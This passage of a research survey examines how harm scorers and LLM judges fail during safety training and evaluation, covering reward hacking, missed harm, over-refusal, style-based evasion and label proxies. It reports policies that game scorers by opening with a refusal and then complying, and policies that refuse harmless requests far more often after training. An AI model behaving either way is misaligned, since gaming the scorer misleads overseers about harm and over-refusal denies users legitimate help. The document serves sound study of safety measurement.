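Mathematics is a cleaner test because the correct answers are known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using a language model to judge each solution and no KL penalty. The judge accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on 200 held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Harm has no such set of known answers, so detecting the same failure in harm scoring requires human labels or another scorer.

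### Missed harm during safety training

Few published experiments measure human-judged harm as a policy trains against a safety score. Dai and colleagues had people compare policies from successive rounds, which shows relative harmlessness but not a harm rate. The upper limit derived earlier for the sensitivity of Pandit and colleagues' cost model was lower on the policy trained against that model than on the other policy, but a lower upper limit doesn't show that sensitivity itself fell.

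The closest study is *Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026). They trained two chat models, from the Llama and Qwen families, against Jev, a commercial scorer that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the reward was higher when the model did not refuse. Two other scorers, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, rated responses throughout training, but their ratings did not affect the reward.

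Lee and colleagues counted a harmful response as a confident miss if Jev was at least 93% sure that it was safe. They then tracked two quantities:

- the share of all responses to harmful prompts that were confident misses, which measures the amount of missed harm;
- the share of harmful responses that were confident misses, which rises as the scorer's sensitivity falls.

Missed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and in seven the drop was larger than chance would explain. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%. But detected harm mostly fell faster, so misses made up a larger share of the remaining harm in 37 of 44 comparisons. This resembles the effect of the filter, except that training also removed some of the harm the scorer missed. A developer who divided the new flagged rate by the old sensitivity would still underestimate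 the remaining harm.

The result reversed when Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to a pass or fail. Missed harm on Llama then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Standard tests would not have revealed this, since the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. Missed harm may have risen because pass/fail rewards carry little information. The algorithm learns by comparing eight responses to the same prompt, and in 92% of these groups all eight received the same reward, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. The cause of the rise remains uncertain, because it was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where gpt-oss-120b detected no significant change.

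Lee and colleagues also had two people label 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had rated controversial or worse, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful", so Qwen3Guard greatly overstated the amount of missed harm. Of the responses that both scorers rated safe, an estimated 0.1% were harmful. The two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they never both labelled the same response in the first group as harmful. Because all 200 responses came from the last 50 training steps, the labels can't show whether human-judged harm rose or fell; the evidence for a fall comes from the two other scorers.

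### Exploiting the scorer and refusing more

A score can fall while harm does not if the policy gives harmful answers that the scorer misses. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that language models can produce answers that mislead safety scorers. Lee and colleagues saw signs of such exploitation when they replaced Jev with WildGuard, the public classifier described earlier. In one of two runs, missed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts, by gpt-oss-120b's standard. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, though no people checked them. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who relied on it alone would have seen no change.

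A score can also fall because the policy refuses harmless requests. For example, a cost model might assign −2 to an answer to a harmless request, −5 to any refusal, and +8 to a harmful answer. If a policy receives 900 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones, answers all the harmless ones, refuses 80 of the dangerous ones, and answers the other 20 harmfully, its average cost is −2.04. If it then also refuses 300 of the harmless requests, the average drops to −2.94, although the same 20 harmful answers remain. The share of answers flagged can likewise fall if the policy stops giving harmless answers containing alarming words that the scorer used to flag.

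Exploiting the scorer lowers its sensitivity and can make a bound on harm false. Refusing harmless requests leaves harmful answers as detectable as before, so a bound based on p/s remains valid. But it makes the assistant less useful, and the lower score gives a false impression of progress, since only refusing dangerous requests reduces harm.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a score rising through refusals. The researchers trained models that read images and text to answer benign questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. With the smallest model, this reward rose throughout training, but a much larger model rated the answers 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than before. Even for a policy with 32 billion parameters, the larger model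 rated more than half of the answers worse. A reward that also compared answers with reference answers improved average quality at every model size. The study used no human ratings, and the researchers chose the flawed reward deliberately, so the result shows that such a reward can have this effect but doesn't indicate how often trained cost models have the same flaw.

Refusals can also increase when training doesn't use a scorer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training on examples of refusals raised the rate of successful defence above 90% for two models, but made them refuse more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

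Lee and colleagues' experiments show why developers should measure refusals as well as harm. The table gives the results for both runs of each kind. OR-Bench-Hard contains prompts that look dangerous but should get an answer. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained policy's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests.

| Policy and reward | Successful HarmBench attacks | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Preferred to the original |
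|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, pass/fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

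With the probability reward, Llama became safer while refusing fewer acceptable prompts, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain its improvement. Qwen also became safer, but its refusals of acceptable prompts rose to about 2.7 times the original rate in one run and 4.3 times in the other, even though the reward discouraged refusals on harmless prompts. Adding a helpfulness score restored much of the lost answer quality, but refusals still varied widely between runs.

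### Countermeasures during training

The most common protection is a KL penalty. Safe RLHF's objective already includes one, as the formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows, so its published results reflect any benefit from the penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial model. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, although they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

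Stopping early helps if the developer knows when to stop. Neth recommends optimizing a proxy until things get worse and then looking for a better proxy, which requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling. For harm, that means labelling responses during training. The bounds in the previous section are too loose to show when to stop, and the rule from Aouad and colleagues concerns average reward.

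Developers can also retrain the scorer on the new policy's responses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing the proxy can lead to the best possible state in their model. But the proof requires the developer to know how much each attribute matters at each moment and to hold constant the attributes the proxy leaves out. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a more modest guarantee that the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. That would rule out reward hacking in the lenient sense, but it sets no limit on harm.

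The successive rounds of Safe RLHF are the main practical example. Each round trained the policy further and introduced a new cost model, so the gain in harmlessness that human evaluators found can't be credited to the new cost models alone. Retraining also requires more labelling as it succeeds, because harmful responses become rarer. In the example of 1,000 responses, labelling 100 at random would turn up about ten harmful ones. After filtering, finding the ten harmful responses that remain would mean labelling all 910.

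Ensembles use several scorers, and pessimistic scores err towards caution where the scorers disagree. If three cost models score a response at −4, −3 and +2, the average is about −1.7, but a pessimistic rule would use +2. The safety margin in HC-RLHF allows for variation among responses, not for doubt about the cost model. Aouad and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that ensembles and pessimistic scores can both reduce overoptimization. They also cite a proof that training on a pessimistic estimate can succeed where training on the plain estimate fails, if the data cover the relevant responses.

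Neither technique helps with a response that every scorer rates as safe, and scorers tend to make the same mistakes. On a public dataset with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Lee and colleagues adjusted two public classifiers to be undecided as often as Jev and tested them on the same data. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 and WildGuard missed 16. Adding Llama-Guard-3 to Jev would therefore catch about half of Jev's misses. If the two models' errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three of the 30.

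Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can learn from a separate scorer kept for evaluation. Among the 910 filtered responses, a second scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and independent errors would flag about nine of the ten harmful ones. If it shared half of the first scorer's misses, it would flag five. A developer who assumed a sensitivity of 90% would then estimate five or six harmful responses instead of ten. Using a newer or larger model as the second scorer doesn't necessarily solve this. In the human-labelled sample from Lee and colleagues, Jev had passed ten harmful responses with high confidence. The small model gpt-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 caught at most one. Ten responses are too few for a reliable estimate, but they don't support the idea that a stronger judge will catch what a cheaper one missed.

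Lee and colleagues recommend tracking missed harm with two separate scorers and having people label a sample of the remaining responses. A second scorer was useful in the WildGuard runs, where only one of the two detected a rise. Developers must also not use an evaluation scorer to make choices about the policy. If they rate many versions with it and release the one with the lowest score, that version is more likely to contain harm that this scorer also misses.

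## How often harm classifiers and judges are wrong on realistic outputs

Most human checks of harm scorers come from research on jailbreaks. This research usually measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets at least one response that a scorer flags. False positives inflate this rate, especially when the attacker tries many times. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently, then 100 harmless responses to one request have about a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. With 100 tries per request, the measured attack success rate would be about 63% even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

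False negatives are the more serious error for a safety guarantee, because false positives only loosen the bound θ ≤ p/s, while false negatives that the developer doesn't know about can make the bound false. A guarantee therefore depends on the scorer's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, whereas researchers who study attacks need to know its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

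Scorers with the same miss rate can have very different false-positive rates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a keyword scorer with human labels on 100 responses. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful responses, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and the keyword scorer 53.2%, enough to greatly inflate an estimate of attack success. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 38 harmful responses, of which each scorer missed five, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

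### A change of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a response affects a judge's verdict. The study used 100 responses, half of them harmful, from a JailbreakBench dataset that three people had labelled. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

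The four scorers were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the classifier released with HarmBench. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each one missed.

| Scorer | Original | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier changed the most. Its false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 when the responses were rewritten as stories, a net increase of 12 misses in 50 harmful responses, which is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's five extra misses are weaker evidence. Three of the four scorers also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses in story form, which suggests that the style lowered their scores in general. The effect was much larger when Eiras and colleagues altered responses to mislead the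 scorers, and one scorer passed all 50 harmful responses as safe.

A change in style alone weakens a guarantee moderately. Suppose the HarmBench classifier flags 1% of a policy's responses. At the 88% sensitivity measured on the original text, the true harm rate is at most 1.1%. If the policy writes stories and the sensitivity is 64%, the limit rises to 1.6%. ShieldGemma's low sensitivity has a larger effect, since the same 1% flag rate gives a limit of 2% even on the original text.

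*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models used as judges, on 596 human-labelled responses.

| Scorer | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last column follows from the other figures, which also imply that people judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The two Qwen judges were usually right when they flagged a response, so their precision would look reassuring in a paper on attacks. But a developer who relied on the smaller one would report a harm rate of 3% instead of 45%. Both are weak models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the wording of those instructions may explain some of the misses. The classifier had an advantage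 because the dataset was built to validate it.

Most of WildGuard's errors seem to overstate compliance, which leaves a safety guarantee intact. The human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that it labels many refusals as compliance and few compliant answers as refusals. Lee and colleagues' policies, which opened with a refusal and then complied, suggest that this pattern may not hold after training against the classifier.

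### The coin-flip audit

The largest human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), reports much worse results. It covers responses from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five ways of making the requests. Raters scored how far each response complied, from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), even if its instructions would fail in practice. Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. In a check of 90 labelling assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

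They then tested four scorers from 2024: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one group of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and on 58% of the corresponding group from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

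Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve, which covers every possible cutoff, was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. This area is the probability that a scorer gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For some requests, the scorers were nearly unanimous but contradicted the human labels, so their agreement did not show that they were right either. One scorer's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other scorers had misjudged. It would have stayed at about 54% if the scorers' errors had been independent.

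Schwinn and colleagues also corrected reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the scorer's precision. Several rates fell sharply, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success became the least successful. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the scorer many chances to flag a harmless response. But the correction may underestimate an attack's success. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and a request has ten flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 92%, assuming independence. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

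#### What the selection of responses does to the result

Schwinn and colleagues first ran every response through StrongREJECT, another scorer from jailbreak research, and had people label only those it flagged. They reasoned that most unflagged responses would be obvious refusals, and that labelling them would use up the budget while adding little information. People judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts give 22% harmful, which fits the paper's remark that low ratings were the most common.

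StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the responses in the sample, and the audit measured how well other scorers handle one scorer's false alarms. These cases are hard because of how the sample was chosen. In an invented set of 10,000 responses, 1,000 are harmful. A first scorer flags 1,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful, and people label only those 1,000. A second scorer flags 300 of the 500 harmful responses in this group and 250 of the 500 harmless ones. Among the other 9,000 responses, it flags 100 of the 500 harmful ones and none of the harmless ones.

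| Second scorer | On the labelled responses | On all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 91.5% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |

The selection makes false positives look far more common than they are. It also makes sensitivity look better than it is, because the harmful responses that the first scorer missed never enter the sample, and scorers tend to miss the same ones. Even within the sample, accuracy alone doesn't determine sensitivity, because a scorer that flagged everything would be right on half of a balanced set and would miss no harmful responses.

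The audit shows that once one scorer has flagged a response to a jailbreak, the others can hardly distinguish a correct flag from a false alarm. This is a serious problem for claims about attacks, but it does not show that scorers are no better than chance on ordinary outputs. For a safety guarantee, the headline result may even be misleading, because it emphasizes false alarms and does not count the harm that scorers miss.

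The choice of StrongREJECT as the filter probably matters a good deal. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven scorers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappa between StrongREJECT and a Claude-based judge was 0.033, so that judge would have picked out a very different set of responses, although the two studies may have used different versions of StrongREJECT.

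The same paper that questions the scorers also offers a subset of 41 of the original 100 requests, on which the scorers do better, averaging 70% accuracy. Part of the gain comes from choosing requests by the scorers' measured accuracy, which favours those where the scorers were lucky. A guarantee tested only on these requests would also cover only the kinds of harm that scorers recognise easily.

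#### An audit that looked at unflagged responses

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of about four million responses from a small Qwen model. Two scorers, Granite and the HarmBench classifier, had rated all of them. The researchers labelled 500 by hand, without seeing the scorers' ratings, and left out 37 they were unsure about. They counted a response as harmful even if it gave only part of the requested content or a degraded version of it.

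The HarmBench classifier did much better by the usual standard for attack research. Of the responses it flagged, 79% were harmful, compared with 14% of those Granite flagged. On the 20 requests that the model resisted most, only 2 of the 97 apparent attack successes flagged by Granite alone were harmful. But Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one of the two flagged, while the HarmBench classifier caught 30%.

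Both figures leave out the harmful responses that neither scorer flagged. Of 96 labelled responses that both had passed, 3 were harmful. About 3.8 million responses passed both scorers, so at that rate nearly 120,000 harmful responses would have gone unflagged. The published precision figures imply that about 30,000 of the flagged responses were harmful. On this estimate, the two scorers together caught about one in five harmful responses, Granite alone about one in six, and the HarmBench classifier alone about one in 17.

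This estimate is very rough because it depends on three labels. At the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 1% of the passed responses were harmful, or some 41,000. Even then, the two scorers together would have missed more harmful responses than they caught. The result is for one small model under heavy attack and uses a broad definition of harm. A stricter definition might exclude some of the three. But when nearly all responses go unflagged, scorers can miss more harmful responses than they catch, even if only a small share of the unflagged ones are harmful.

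### Disagreement among judges

Researchers can measure how much judges disagree, without human labels, by giving them the same responses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports success rates from 6% to 88% for one attack when only the judge model changed. The judges were three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Their remedy is to have a model read only the response and infer which request it answers. A model then checks whether the inferred request or a similar decoy is closer to the original request. A response counts as a successful attack only if the inferred request is closer in most of these comparisons. This reduced the spread from 82 percentage points to 12. The method is designed to avoid false positives, even at the risk of missing some harm, but in a preliminary test it still produced 30% to 66% fewer false negatives than StrongREJECT's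 rubric.

Davis and colleagues also prove that, after an adjustment for errors in the comparisons, the true success rate is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − α, where α is an upper bound on the share of harmful responses from which the method can't recover the request. This bound has the same form as p/s. They report that α is not small in practice, so the method tends to underestimate the true rate. Judges whose estimates agree within 12 points can still all be too low, which would be tolerable in a paper on attacks but not in a guarantee.

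Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, looked at less obvious harms. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and 56 about violence, crime and similar topics. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini itself, then answered yes or no to whether each response was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, included warnings and was culturally sensitive. The researchers repeated the test with translations into five languages, and with paraphrases of the answers to the first 300 questions.

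Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, much as kappa does. On whether a response was safe, the six judges had an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61 for the violent topics, depending on the language. For regulated advice and automated decisions, alpha was slightly below zero in every language, although any two judges gave the same answer about three quarters of the time. Alpha can be this low despite frequent agreement because two judges who each called 85% of the responses safe at random would still agree on 74.5% of them.

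Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions. Claude Haiku labeled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while GPT-4o-mini labeled all of it safe, and neither had misread the text. Without human labels, the study can't determine which judge was closer to a stated definition, or whether the errors were false positives or false negatives. But whenever two judges disagree, one must be wrong by any single definition, so with 26% disagreement in English, the average error rate of the six judges is at least 13%.

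Individual judges were inconsistent too. Gemini labeled one answer safe in English but labeled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, which the English version also lacked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that Gemini was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. For advice on money or visas, an omission may be the only thing that makes a response harmful.

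### Apologies and overconfidence

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how far judges rely on surface features of a response. It used 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, judges compared a response with a copy of the same response that opened with an apology, and the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology almost every time, while Command R tended to prefer the original and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

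A more realistic test compared responses from two different models and added the apology to every response from one of them. That model's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Larger judges agreed with people somewhat more often but were not consistently more robust. Overall agreement with the human majority was between 62% and 71%.

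These judges are old, but Chittepu and colleagues also used one of them, gpt-4o-mini, to compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. An apology shifted that judge's win rates by 12 points, so part of HC-RLHF's lead could be due to wording if one policy apologises more often than the other. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested the judges on comparisons, so their results don't include false positive or false negative rates. A preference for apologies would still tend to make a judge miss harmful answers that open with one.

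Some scorers report a probability of harm, which developers may want to use directly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked the probabilities of nine harm classifiers on 12 datasets. They grouped verdicts by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A classifier that reports 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time has an error of 20 points. For verdicts on responses, the average error ranged from 11 points for the best classifier to 28 points for the Llama version of the HarmBench classifier. Most of these errors came from overconfidence.

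Limiting the average classifier score, as CS-RLHF does, limits the harm rate only if the scores are accurate probabilities of harm. If a classifier gives 1,000 responses a score of 0.02 each and 100 of them are harmful, the harm rate is 10%, not 2%. The published error figure doesn't show whether a classifier understates harm, as in this example, or overstates it, and only understating it would make a guarantee false. Rescaling the scores reduced the average error for eight of the nine classifiers, usually by two or three points, but it changed no verdicts and so caught no additional harm.

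Liu, Huang and colleagues also found that the classifiers' performance depended on which model had written the responses. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 80% on responses from Llama 2 and 94.5% on those from Zephyr. The first Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44% to 75% across ten models. A developer who checks a classifier on one model's responses therefore can't assume it will perform the same on another's.

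The researchers also replaced responses with a blank space, which can't be harmful. After harmless prompts, three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank an average 63% or so probability of being safe. After harmful prompts, the figure was between 16% and 29%. The classifiers were partly scoring the prompt instead of the response, which would lead them to wrongly flag refusals of dangerous requests as harmful.

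### Better results with newer judges

Several studies from 2026 found that newer general models agree well with people about which outputs are harmful. In *Chain of Risk*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 rated 80 items alongside three human annotators. The kappa between the models and the people was 0.74 on whether a final response was unsafe, and the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 between a Claude judge and a person who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The responses were in English, Chinese and a mixture of both. If half of them were harmful, a kappa of 0.86 would correspond to about 93% agreement.

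These judges are stronger than the scorers in the coin-flip audit, but their tests were also easier because no other scorer had filtered the responses for difficult cases. Nobody has separated the effect of stronger judges from that of easier tests. The small human-labelled sample from Lee and colleagues suggests that even a strong judge can do well on a general sample and still miss most of the harm that remains after training against a different scorer.

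Judges also still have difficulty with specialised subjects. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests a judge on 100 conversations between a client and a simulated counsellor. The judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that human annotators considered harmful, but the kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The sample covered seven categories of harm and probably contained few harmless replies. A judge that flags nearly everything in such a sample will catch most harmful replies while hardly distinguishing them from harmless ones.

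The table shows which of the two errors each study measured.

| Study | Human labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 responses in four styles | Yes | Yes |
| Gao | 596 responses | Yes | Yes |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 responses | Yes | Yes |
| Schwinn and colleagues | 6,642 responses, all flagged by StrongREJECT | Only among flagged responses | Not for harm that StrongREJECT missed |
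| *Escaping Alignment* | 463 responses | Yes | Yes, but with only 96 unflagged responses |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | None | No | No |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs | No | No |
| Liu, Huang and colleagues | 12 public datasets | Combined with false negatives | Combined with false positives |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 items | Combined in kappa | Combined in kappa |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 conversations | Combined in kappa | Yes |

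The number of harmful responses in a sample limits how well it can measure a scorer's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. Even if a scorer misses none, it must be tested on at least 59 randomly chosen harmful responses before a developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is at least 95%. Eiras and colleagues had 50. Gao had about 270, enough for a useful estimate, but the only scorer that did well on them was the one the dataset was built to validate.

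## From a harm label to harm in the world

Even if a scorer matched its human labels perfectly, so that the flagged rate p equalled the true harm rate θ, a limit on θ would only limit how often raters call a text harmful. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages between a jailbreak and its consequences. The user gets past the model's safety training, the model supplies useful information, the user carries out the instructions, and harm follows. A rater who reads the response cannot observe the last two stages.

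Labels can overstate harm or miss it. If raters label useless responses harmful along with dangerous ones, θ is too high, but an upper limit on θ still limits the share of responses that do damage, as it does with a scorer's false positives. A response that does damage without being labeled harmful is like a false negative, so the share that do damage is at most θ plus the share of such responses. These shares don't measure the amount of damage, and a thousand insults may do less harm than one response that helps somebody make a weapon.

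### Compliant answers and useful answers

Many labelling rules measure whether the model complied with the request. In the audit from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, instructions could count as harmful even if they were incomplete or heavily caveated, or would fail in practice.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) distinguishes complying with a request from giving a useful answer. It found that earlier evaluation methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgments. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the user gets a poor answer. The paper's scorer, StrongREJECT, is meant to measure how much useful information a response gives.

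Under StrongREJECT's rubric, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge decides whether the response refuses, then scores how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5, choosing the higher score when in doubt. The judge also comments on errors in the response but doesn't score correctness, so detailed, confident instructions can get full marks even if they are wrong. Someone would need expert knowledge, or would have to try the instructions, to find out whether they work.

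*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites similar findings from Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025). Judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge, and a large share of apparently successful jailbreaks produced answers that were made up or useless in practice.

Chen and colleagues trained their own model to judge usefulness. The table shows its verdicts on Llama3.2-3B's responses to 120 requests from each of four public collections, sent without a jailbreak. The middle column shows how many responses counted as successful attacks under each collection's usual test, which either checks for refusal phrases or uses a judge.

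| Collection | Successful attacks | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 35.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 6.7% | 14.2% |

Chen and colleagues discuss the AdvBench result, where most of the apparent successes were useless. But on the other three collections, more responses were useful than successful, so some useful responses did not count as successes. Their judge mainly checks whether the response contains what the user asked for, so it too is close to a measure of compliance. They tested the judge on 253 examples that three annotators had labelled unanimously, which leaves out disputed cases.

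A compliance label still has an advantage over a usefulness label, because it depends less on how capable the model is. A policy that gives wrong instructions for a weapon today may give correct ones once its developer improves the underlying model. If the developer had counted the wrong instructions as safe, the harm rate would then jump, even though the policy was no more likely to answer than before.

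Labels can also miss harm. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes HelpBench, a test by researchers at University College London and Google. Its 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security were adapted from Reddit posts, and experts wrote a checklist for each answer. The 18 models scored about 82% on average, but one in ten responses scored below 65%. When a user asked how to remove spyware from a phone, most models gave the technical steps but didn't warn that suddenly removing it could alert an abuser and provoke violence.

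A rater looking for violence, crime or hate would probably see a helpful answer to a reasonable question. Whether the answer is dangerous depends on who lives with the user, which the rater doesn't know. The checklists catch such omissions because experts anticipated them, but HelpBench did not track what happened to any users.

### Weighing severity by the chance of execution

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of whether anyone could act on a response:

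Expected harm = severity × P(the user carries out the harmful act | the response).

Severity runs from 1, for minor harm, to 5, for threats to civilisation. Probability is estimated from the cost of execution, a rating of the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. A rating of 1 means anyone with basic internet skills could carry out the act, such as writing a threatening message, and 5 means it is close to impossible. The assumed probability falls as the rating rises.

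The definition doesn't specify how fast the probability falls as cost rises. Suppose it is 20% at cost 1 and 0.1% at cost 5. Help with a common scam (severity 2, cost 1) would then have an expected harm of 0.4, while help with a civilisation-ending weapon (severity 5, cost 5) would have an expected harm of 0.005. The scam is rated 80 times worse only because the formula counts the weapon as just two and a half times as severe. The severity levels are ranks, and multiplying a rank by a probability doesn't give an amount of damage. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing levels of cost and severity separately, without calculating expected harm.

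Those experiments suggest that safety tests concentrate on the wrong requests. The unsafe prompts in two large collections of real chatbot conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average in the benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. Models also refused requests that were hard to carry out more reliably than easy ones of the same severity. At severity 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 6.9% of the requests at cost 1, 1.1% at cost 2 and none at cost 5. Chen and colleagues call this "inverse risk calibration" because, at a given severity, the easiest acts are the most likely to happen.

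They also trained a simple classifier to recognise refusals from the internal activations of Llama3.2-3B. The refusal signal was much stronger for severe requests than for minor ones, but it did not rise steadily with cost. They conclude that the model has no internal representation of cost. But the classifier was trained only to detect refusals, so the result shows at most that refusals don't track cost, and the model could still represent cost elsewhere.

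The estimate of execution is itself an indirect proxy. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the cost of each prompt without seeing the response, so a brilliant answer and a useless one get the same rating, even though the formula requires the probability given the response. Its ratings matched those of human annotators exactly for 68% of 115 prompts and were within one level for 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because gpt-4o-mini came within one level for 92% of the prompts while matching exactly on only 42%. The annotators were also estimating, and nobody observed whether people carried out the acts. Cost also leaves out motive, though an easy crime may be rarer than a difficult one if fewer people want to commit it.

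### A laboratory trial with novices

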